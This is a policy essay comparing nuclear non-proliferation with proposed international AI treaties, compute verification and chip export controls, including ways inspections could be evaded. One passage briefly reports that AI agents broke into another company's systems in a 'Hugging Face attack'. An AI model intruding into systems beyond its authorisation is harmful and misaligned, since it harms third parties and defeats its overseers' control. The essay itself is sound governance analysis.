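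A Secure Chips Agreement would take the role of the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that didn't meet the agency's standards. This copies the export rule in Article III. The chip-producing countries would give up some sales, and countries that wanted to train frontier models would accept supervision so that they could keep buying chips.

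As a reward for joining, permission to buy chips has an advantage over a reactor. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not easily collect its reward and then leave. But permission to buy expensive chips is worth little to a country that can't afford them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found only 39 countries with public cloud computing regions, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. Most other countries would give up little by promising not to train frontier models, because they can't train them anyway. They might reasonably ask for money, or for access to models on terms that a foreign company can't change at will.

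Gomes thinks open-weight models are one of the few ways poorer countries can build their own AI capacity. He expects that if a treaty restricted these models without offering a supervised alternative, people would turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. An agency that wanted these countries' support would therefore have to offer benefits at least as useful as the models they can already download. That could be expensive, and the most useful models may also be the most dangerous to share.

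China is the most important country that might refuse. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to existing chip controls and American fears of espionage. He also expects complaints from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips. He replies that the United States already restricts chip sales and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. That is a fair argument that the agreement would improve on export controls. But an agency without China would do much less to reduce extinction risk, because it would leave out the main rival of the United States, as the NPT would have done without the Soviet Union.

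Belfield also suggests that the United States, its allies and their companies pool frontier training in a joint project, and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. Chinese leaders would probably see this as a bid for a monopoly, much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan.

A more basic problem, Robichaud writes in Asterisk, is that a misaligned civilian AI could be as dangerous as a military one, so a promise to use AI only for peaceful purposes would not remove the danger. Belfield expects tests of new models to show governments which risks are real, so that they can agree on standards for civilian systems too. But existing tests can't show that a model is safe, as David Krueger told the Canadian ethics committee, so the agency might have to approve models without knowing whether they are safe.

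### Chips for Peace and NPT+

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe modelled "Chips for Peace" on Eisenhower's programme. Hatz summarises it as three commitments: members would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce its risks, share its benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs such as chips from countries that stay out. The first commitment would be more demanding for the leading countries than the NPT is, since it would apply to their own companies. The second is what other countries would get in return, and its value would depend on details such as who chooses the recipients and whether they can count on the supply.

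Nicholas Emery-Xu and his colleagues use the name "NPT+" for a non-proliferation regime with added norms on how countries that have the technology may use it. For nuclear weapons, the most important norm is the taboo against firing them. For AI, the leading countries might promise not to let a model control nuclear weapons, but could keep building more capable models. Other countries would give up the technology and get some protection from its misuse.

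Both plans depend on a club of advanced countries, and Hatz warns that such clubs risk dividing the world into those that have the technology and those that don't. The leaders could accept either plan fairly easily because they would keep their lead. But the usual extinction scenario begins with a system that one of the leaders builds by accident, and norms of use would do little to prevent that. Domestic regulation might help, but only if governments were willing to stop their own companies.

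### A halt that binds the leaders

The draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt development for everyone, possibly for decades. Its rules depend on how much compute a developer uses to train a model:

- Below 10²² operations, developers could train without approval.
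- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, apart from approved exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train a successor in the usual way.

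The draft also forbids research that would make training more efficient. Its authors cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ after

log 20 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.7 years,

so a limit on computation alone would soon stop working. The NPT contains no comparable ban on physics research.

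Under the NPT, the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the others agreed not to acquire them. Under this draft treaty, the United States and China would give up the most because they are closest to superintelligence. The researchers acknowledge that the treaty would end the United States' technological lead, impose losses on industry and delay useful AI. In return, the two countries would mainly get safety from each other's mistakes and their own. Other members could share in security and supervised AI infrastructure, while countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. The draft also mentions a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and suggests that incentives could similarly help keep AI researchers away from forbidden projects.

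The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for a rule that binds everyone. Its members, including the United States and Russia, had to destroy the chemical weapons they possessed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrows from both that convention and the NPT. But countries with nuclear weapons could give up chemical weapons without losing much power, whereas many American and Chinese officials think AI will determine which country leads the world.

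A simple calculation shows what would make a leading country accept a halt. Suppose its government thinks that racing ends in human extinction with probability *p*. If not, it wins the race with probability *q*. Let a halt be worth 0, winning +1, losing −1 and extinction −10. The government should prefer a halt if

10*p* > (1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1).

A country that expects to win 70 per cent of the time should accept a halt if it estimates the risk of extinction at more than about 4 per cent. A country with an even chance of winning should accept at any risk above zero. The values assigned to the outcomes are invented, and a government that cares about its rival's victory above all else would choose very different ones. But the calculation suggests that the leading country is the most likely to refuse, and that evidence about the risk matters most to that country. The calculation also assumes that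 nobody cheats. A government that expected its rival to train in secret would demand inspections before it stopped, or refuse to stop at all.

The Trump administration currently rejects global control of AI, so it would almost certainly refuse this treaty. China might also object, because both countries would face the same limit on new training but American companies could keep using the stronger models they already have. Each side could therefore think the other got the better deal. The researchers admit that the political will for a halt does not exist, and suggest that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

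A halt would answer the usual complaint about the NPT, since no country could legally build what others may not, but it would create another inequality in who makes the decisions. The draft gives control to an executive council that would initially consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. The draft compares this council to the IAEA board that oversees nuclear safeguards, but that board has 35 members. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from Washington and Beijing, although France is a permanent member of the Security Council. France and India would probably ask for seats. Adding them would make the treaty fairer, but because the council acts by consensus, each new member could also block its decisions.

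The NPT's withdrawal rule would be risky in an AI treaty of this kind. Members can leave the NPT with three months' notice, which gives other countries some time to respond before a former member can build a nuclear arsenal. But the most capable AI models take only months to train, so a country that kept its chips could begin training when its notice expired and finish before other countries agreed on sanctions. The proposal considers dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, which might delay a departing country by a decade or more, but rejects this because people would also lose the AI services they already use.

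## Inspection of nuclear material and of computing power

An AI treaty would need a way to catch countries that train models in secret. The IAEA looks for cheating mainly by counting nuclear material. A country reports what it has, and inspectors check that it is still there. Most researchers who design inspections for AI want to count chips instead. Chips are fairly easy to count, but establishing what they have computed is much harder, and each year developers need fewer chips to get the same result.

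### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons has to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the government then declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites, and gives the IAEA the floor plans. Inspectors compare the plans with the buildings during construction and afterwards, partly to look for hidden rooms.

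Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because it gives them details to check. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But according to the shipping documents, the barite was for acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor.

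Plant operators record what enters and leaves each area. From time to time they take stock and calculate

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a store starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, it should hold 110 kg. A count of 108 kg leaves 2 kg to explain. The scales may be imprecise, some plutonium may be stuck in a pipe, or someone may have taken it.

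The IAEA judges such losses against a "significant quantity", roughly what a country needs to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The amounts are larger for material that needs more processing: 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Critics think a bomb could be made with between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

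Accounting works less well in a very large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record who approaches it. If nobody has touched a container since the last visit, inspectors don't have to measure its contents again.

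During a visit, inspectors count items, weigh them and test them with radiation detectors. They check many containers quickly in case someone has stolen a lot from a few, and measure a random sample precisely in case someone has taken a little from each of many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.

Inspection also has to detect a loss of nuclear material in time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb components, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. In practice, this means checking separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about every month, spent fuel every three months, and low-enriched uranium every year. But the IAEA estimates that plutonium already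 in metal form takes only 7 to 10 days to convert, so a well-prepared country could finish between two monthly visits. Random inspections reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

When the figures don't match, the IAEA asks the government to explain, and may repeat the count or request wider access. Each year it draws a conclusion about every country it can assess. In 2024 it did so for 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had agreements based on an old text for countries with very little nuclear material. According to an IAEA report, that text suspends both the requirement to submit a first report and the agency's right to inspect.

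The IAEA's safeguards operation is small. An agency leaflet that the American Nuclear Society posted for a 2021 meeting lists 918 safeguards staff and contractors, 1,563 cameras and 24,800 seals. It gives a regular budget of 138.6 million euros, plus 18.9 million in extra funds. Baker puts the agency's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million, or less than $1 million per country. These figures are a few years old, but the workload has changed little. The leaflet lists 1,314 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and the IAEA reported over 1,300 for 2024.

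### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq passed these checks for years. Inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site and at secret plants elsewhere. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and within months they uncovered a large weapons programme.

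The inspectors had mostly done what their agreement with Iraq required, which was to check declared material. The agreement gave them very little power to look for secret plants. Baker reports two common explanations for this limit, though he notes that experts offer little evidence for them. One is that the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find such plants. The other is that they thought most countries would find it too difficult to build a complete production chain in secret.

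In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol to close the gap. A country that accepts it also declares its mines, its centrifuge factories and any nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and ask to take samples almost anywhere else. Wiping a cloth across a surface can pick up uranium particles long after the equipment is gone.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary. In 2024 it was in force in 137 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements, and Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* reports that the agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared activities. War can also limit inspections. According to a European Union statement, the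 agency could not conclude that all of Ukraine's nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of the material it had declared.

No country is known to have diverted a bomb's worth of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq planned to in 1990. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that these safeguards missed. The protocol has had no known failure of that kind. Baker still calls it nearly untested because, by his count, only Iran has pursued a weapon while applying it. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. Baker adds that the IAEA depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

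An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

### The amount of compute that matters

An AI treaty would also need something like a significant quantity. Most proposals set a number of operations, which inspectors can convert into chips. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level in Senator Hawley's bill, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

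10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer could therefore finish the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty cites, an equally capable model soon takes far fewer chips:

| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Chips needed for 100 days |
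|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

Faster chips would reduce the last column further.

A treaty that fixed its threshold at 10²⁶ operations would therefore no longer cover the original model after a year. After three years, a developer just under the limit could train a model that would have taken nearly 27 times as much computation at the start. The yearly factor of three is an estimate, but a slower rate would only delay the problem.

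Plutonium is different because physics sets how much of it a chain reaction needs. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg, and the IAEA can still use a figure of 8 kg. Nuclear technology has improved too, since better designs need less plutonium and modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster than older ones, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen by two thirds every year.

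Greater efficiency also shortens the time inspectors have to detect a run. A year later, the run that first took 100 days would take about 33 days on all 29,000 chips, so a developer could start and finish it between two quarterly inspections.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold regularly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest an expert panel that could do this quickly, much as the European Commission can revise the threshold in the EU's AI Act without the full legislative process. The panel would track models' scores on a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. The paper also proposes a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

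A limit that the panel can lower seems better than a fixed one, but a company could keep its most efficient method secret, and the panel would then lower the limit too late. Each reduction would also subject more people to inspection. A limit of 1,100 chips would apply to many organisations with no interest in building superintelligence, and inspectors would have to visit them all.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that no regime could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, and that inspection should cover the most advanced models so that governments can prepare defences before others catch up. That makes sense for hacking, since defenders can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses first. Extra time helps less against loss of control, because nobody yet knows what the defence would be. A delay would reduce extinction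 risk only if researchers used it to find a defence.

### Checking chips and what they compute

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the declared computers do the work their owners reported?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the same computers also do something their owners left out?
- Does anyone have a large number of undeclared chips?

Anyone trying to cheat will look for the question that inspectors answer worst, so strong answers to three of the four questions are not much use if the answer to the fourth is weak.

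The IAEA's routine carries over best to the location of chips. In Baker's 2023 design, every advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and governments would report where each one was. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them. Each random pick has a 2.9 per cent chance of landing on a missing chip, so the chance of finding at least one in *n* picks is

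1 − 0.971ⁿ,

which reaches 90 per cent at 79 picks. If only 9,600 chips are missing, because better algorithms have made that number sufficient, inspectors need 239 picks. That is still easy. But sampling reveals nothing about chips that were never on the register, so Baker would also monitor chip factories, follow shipments on video and supervise the destruction of old chips.

He thinks these inspections would directly cost about as much as the IAEA's, or at most ten times as much relative to the size of the world economy. When he wrote, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year, and the world had an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres. The number of data centres is therefore not a serious obstacle.

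Inspectors might not have to travel for every check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor directs someone with a camera around a data centre. It also proposes a new test in which a buyer must send back a particular chip at short notice. A buyer who had illegally passed the chip on would struggle to produce it.

None of this shows what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues propose three technical ways to find out.

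Chips could keep their own records. Many already have secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run, and that software could keep a signed log of the chip's work. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced a related feature called Confidential Computing, which protects data even while a chip processes it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions. A government would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer, which is difficult if it belongs to the country under inspection.

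Alternatively, inspectors could attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with what the owner declared. Both sides would check these devices in advance. This could work with chips that people already own, but nobody has built suitable devices and shown that they work against someone determined to cheat.

The last approach resembles the balance of inputs and outputs at a nuclear plant. Developers would save copies of a model at many points during training. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches on trusted computers and check whether they got the same model. They would also use power meters to estimate the data centre's total computation, then subtract the work they had confirmed. The rest might be idle time or a secret run. As with plutonium, large sites make this harder. In a data centre with 300,000 chips, a 10 per cent error equals 30,000 chips, enough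 for the 10²⁶ run in the earlier example.

Inspectors can also learn from the people who work on a project. A big training run needs many staff, and a treaty could protect those who report violations and let inspectors interview the rest. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 per cent. Governments would choose loyal staff and threaten them, so the real chances could be much lower. Automated research may also reduce the number of people who know about a project.

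Auditors inside companies would have more access than visiting inspectors, but they would still depend on how much the company shows them. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company still redacted the most important evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level scale for AI audits. At the top level, auditors arrive at short notice, take some chips apart and watch continuously for deception. The researchers who devised the scale call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

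| Method | Nuclear counterpart | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and spot checks | Declared stocks and inspections | Techniques exist, but no international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Plant inspection | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Records kept by chips | Unattended instruments | Basic features on sale; secure enough versions still to be developed |
| Devices on cables between chips | Measurement of material flows | Design |
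| Power meters and repeated training | Material balance | Design, though ordinary power meters exist |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Interviews and tips | Usable now, effectiveness unknown |
| Intelligence agencies | Same | In use, but other countries may distrust the findings |

Inspectors could start checking buildings and interviewing people soon, but they could not yet reliably confirm what a rival's chips had computed. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. Their report is a working paper without formal peer review, and these answers may fail once skilled engineers try to defeat them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the methods.

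Later work hasn't settled which combination of measures to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight earlier sets of proposals. Five include tamper-proof cameras and four include records kept by chips, but only one would move chips into a limited number of monitored facilities. Moving them would make nearly all the other measures easier, but owners would probably resist giving up control over where their most valuable equipment is kept.

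### What inspectors could still miss

A developer could spread a training run over many sites. If 60 buildings shared the 29,000 chips, each would hold fewer than 500, and none would look like a place to train a frontier model. Baker and colleagues would count all the chips one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are. They would also set the thresholds for individual checks at perhaps half the level that matters, so that small violations could not add up to a large one. Both rules depend on inspectors knowing who controls the chips, and an organisation could conceal its control by spreading the chips among several companies.

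It could also put them in an undeclared building. Critics of the nuclear analogy in Hatz's review point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, and a removed chip leaves nothing like uranium particles behind. But at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 29,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts, which should be noticeable to anyone who monitors power supplies or looks for cooling equipment in satellite images. A year later, 9,600 chips would do the same work and draw about 13 megawatts, as much as plenty of ordinary factories use. Inspectors would need tips from intelligence agencies and a right to visit suspicious sites, as they do under the Additional Protocol.

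Chips can also be dangerous when they run a model that has already been trained, and someone can get a capable model without training it, perhaps by downloading or stealing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting the speed of connections between chips, because training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Inspectors could then distinguish training from running a model more easily, but people could still run whatever models they had.

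Inspectors could check how a company uses finished models by rerunning a sample of past inputs and comparing the new answers with the originals. The same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so inspectors would have to distinguish harmless variation from a secretly altered model. They would also need stored copies of what users had typed, much of which is private. A dangerous model running on a few dozen chips would fall below the scale that most of these methods cover.

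Accurate declarations would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. OpenAI could have truthfully reported every chip it used in training and tests, and inspectors could have confirmed the report, but the agents could still have broken into another company's systems. Inspectors can confirm that a developer followed a rule, but someone still has to write a rule that makes the agents safe. Baker and colleagues treat writing that rule as a separate, unsolved problem.

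Secrecy is probably the hardest political obstacle. Nuclear inspectors can do much of their work with scales and radiation detectors, without learning how to build a better reactor. AI inspectors may need to test the model itself, which a spy could copy in full. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States once rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. AI companies have at least as much to lose from disclosure.

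The proposed answer is a small group of computers that both sides guard. The developer would load the model, the inspectors would load their tests, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" could come out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also sees the central difficulty as proving compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets. Its report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), considers five families of possible agreements. The report makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions are more robust, according to a summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank with two contributors to the report.

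Some precedents are encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely more sensitive than the location of a data centre. Baker also cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking confidential safeguards information since 1970. But that report came from the agency itself, and a leaked AI model would be worth far more to a rival than most records of plutonium stocks.

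Inspection could also give someone too much power. If chips ran only with an inspectorate's approval, whoever controlled the inspectorate could shut down a country's hospitals and banks as well as its forbidden training runs. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such shutdown, and would exempt small computers. These limits would ease LeCun's worry about centralised control, but each would also make cheating easier.

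Baker thinks governments should build a limited system before they need a strong one. The IAEA's inspections began with a few research reactors and later covered whole countries, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. Checks on exported chips could be a similar start for AI, giving inspectors practice before a treaty exists. But governments gave nuclear inspectors the power to look for secret sites only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. If an AI inspectorate's first failure involved a system that nobody could shut down, governments might not be able to strengthen inspections afterwards.

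## Export controls on nuclear supplies and on AI chips

A government that can't buy the right equipment has to build it, which takes time and gives inspectors more to find. Nuclear suppliers have agreed since the 1970s on what they will sell and on what terms. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The nuclear controls slowed several weapons programmes, though they rarely ended one by themselves. Chip controls have a further weakness, since they don't prevent people from sending a trained model abroad without any chips.

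### The nuclear suppliers and the Khan network

Under supplier controls, countries that make a certain kind of equipment agree on a list of items to restrict, and each requires its own companies to get a licence before exporting them. The buyer has to accept conditions, usually inspections and a promise not to resell without permission. Suppliers act together mainly to avoid undercutting one another, because a seller that insists on inspections will lose the order to a competitor that doesn't.

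The NPT requires its members to demand safeguards when they export nuclear equipment, but it doesn't list the equipment. In 1971 a group of supplier countries began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to write the list, which they published in 1974. People call it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement.

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the NPT, and neither had France, a major supplier that had also stayed out of the Zangger Committee. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan therefore started separate talks in London, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the group added a list of equipment with both nuclear and ordinary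 uses. It also made major nuclear sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material.

The group now has 48 members. It decides by consensus, and its decisions aren't legally binding. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from the 1992 condition. This allowed India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, to buy foreign reactors while keeping its nuclear weapons.

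Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found the gaps in this system. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. The lists covered complete centrifuges but omitted many components, so Pakistan bought those separately. In 1978 a British MP, Frank Allaun, asked in Parliament about the sale of inverters, which control the speed of a centrifuge's motor. Britain then tightened its rules, but Pakistan had already received some inverters.

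From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It had parts made in countries with weak export laws, including at a factory in Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying thousands of these parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

It is hard to say how much the controls delayed these programmes, because nobody knows how fast they would have gone otherwise. France cancelled the sale of a plutonium plant to Pakistan in 1978, but Pakistan used enriched uranium instead and tested weapons in 1998. Libya spent years buying equipment and never got a working enrichment plant. The controls did least to slow North Korea's first bombs, because the country had its own uranium and built a reactor that resembled a British design from the 1950s whose details were public.

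### Who makes AI chips

A few companies do nearly all the work at most stages of making an AI chip. Nvidia and its competitors design the chips, and factories print the circuits onto silicon, using machines that use extreme ultraviolet light for the most advanced chips. Other companies supply high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Concentration |
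|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | The only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | Around nine tenths of the most advanced chips, by common estimates |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | Nearly the whole market |
| Design | Nvidia, United States | Data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 |
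| Data centres | United States, then China | About 75 and 15 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in 2025 |

The Nvidia figure comes from *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). The data-centre shares, which Gomes cites, are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute. Revenue doesn't measure market share, and Google and others design their own chips, so buyers have more choice among chip designers than among lithography machines.

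Lithography machines are probably the best place to apply controls. ASML has sold only a few hundred extreme ultraviolet machines, compared with many millions of chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Because the machines take years to copy, they are also more like centrifuge plants than chips are. Chinese factories use older machines, which need more steps for the same result and produce more faulty chips.

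The United States can also control exports of chips made in other countries. Its rules cover foreign products that depend on American software or equipment, which include nearly every advanced chip. It can therefore impose controls before negotiating with other countries, whereas nuclear suppliers had to persuade each other.

### American controls on China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It updated the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

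President Trump then loosened the chip controls. BIS had almost always refused applications to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip two generations behind the newest. In January 2026 it began to consider them individually. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let an exporter ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to American customers. It also required an American laboratory to test samples and buyers to screen their own customers.

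These terms look like the conditions on a nuclear sale, but the laboratory only confirms how powerful the chips are before export. The rule sets up no regular inspection of what they compute afterwards. Several conditions protect American supply, and none concerns whether a buyer can control the models it trains.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but the sales still went badly because Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips and restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is enough for about twenty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each using 29,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. CBS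 News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason.

Chinese companies had also been using chips without importing them, by renting time on them in someone else's data centre. The 2023 rules stopped these companies from buying the best chips through foreign branches but didn't clearly ban renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

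A new rule to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass the chips on. Khan's network had its centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. The country's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

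The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. If each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a customer at the limit could perform

750 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴

operations in 100 days. That is about a fortieth of 10²⁶. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, 750 chips will do the work of today's 10²⁶ run in a little over three years, so BIS would have to keep lowering this limit too.

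The Soviet Union belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group from the start, because both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from others. The chip controls are aimed at China, the second AI power. They have more in common with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. China can retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and it could restrict rare earths again, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes. Each new control probably also makes China less willing to join a treaty on extinction risk, unless Washington is willing to trade the controls away.

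### Smuggling

The best-documented smuggling case is fairly small. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than a fifth of what the 10²⁶ run needs.

The total is certainly larger, but estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. US authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of those chips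 may have reached China. If a tenth did, they would be worth more than seven times the value of the Justice Department's case. But nobody has proved that any did, and much of Megaspeed's business was renting out chips in Southeast Asia.

Enforcement also depends on the supplier's own officials. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council, unusually, directed and wrote the rule that BIS issued. Nuclear export controls had the same problem when a supplier's government valued an export order or an alliance more than non-proliferation.

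### Whether suppliers can withhold what AI needs

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Computing power comes closest, but smugglers already move chips, Chinese companies can eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number that developers need. Export controls also give buyers a reason to find substitutes. The article proposes building instead on standards bodies that manage technology many countries already have, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

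Defenders of compute controls, such as Girish Sastry and his colleagues, reply that chips are physical objects that officials can count, and that very few firms can make them. But as Gomes points out, they expect people to evade the controls through smuggling, cloud services and large numbers of weaker chips.

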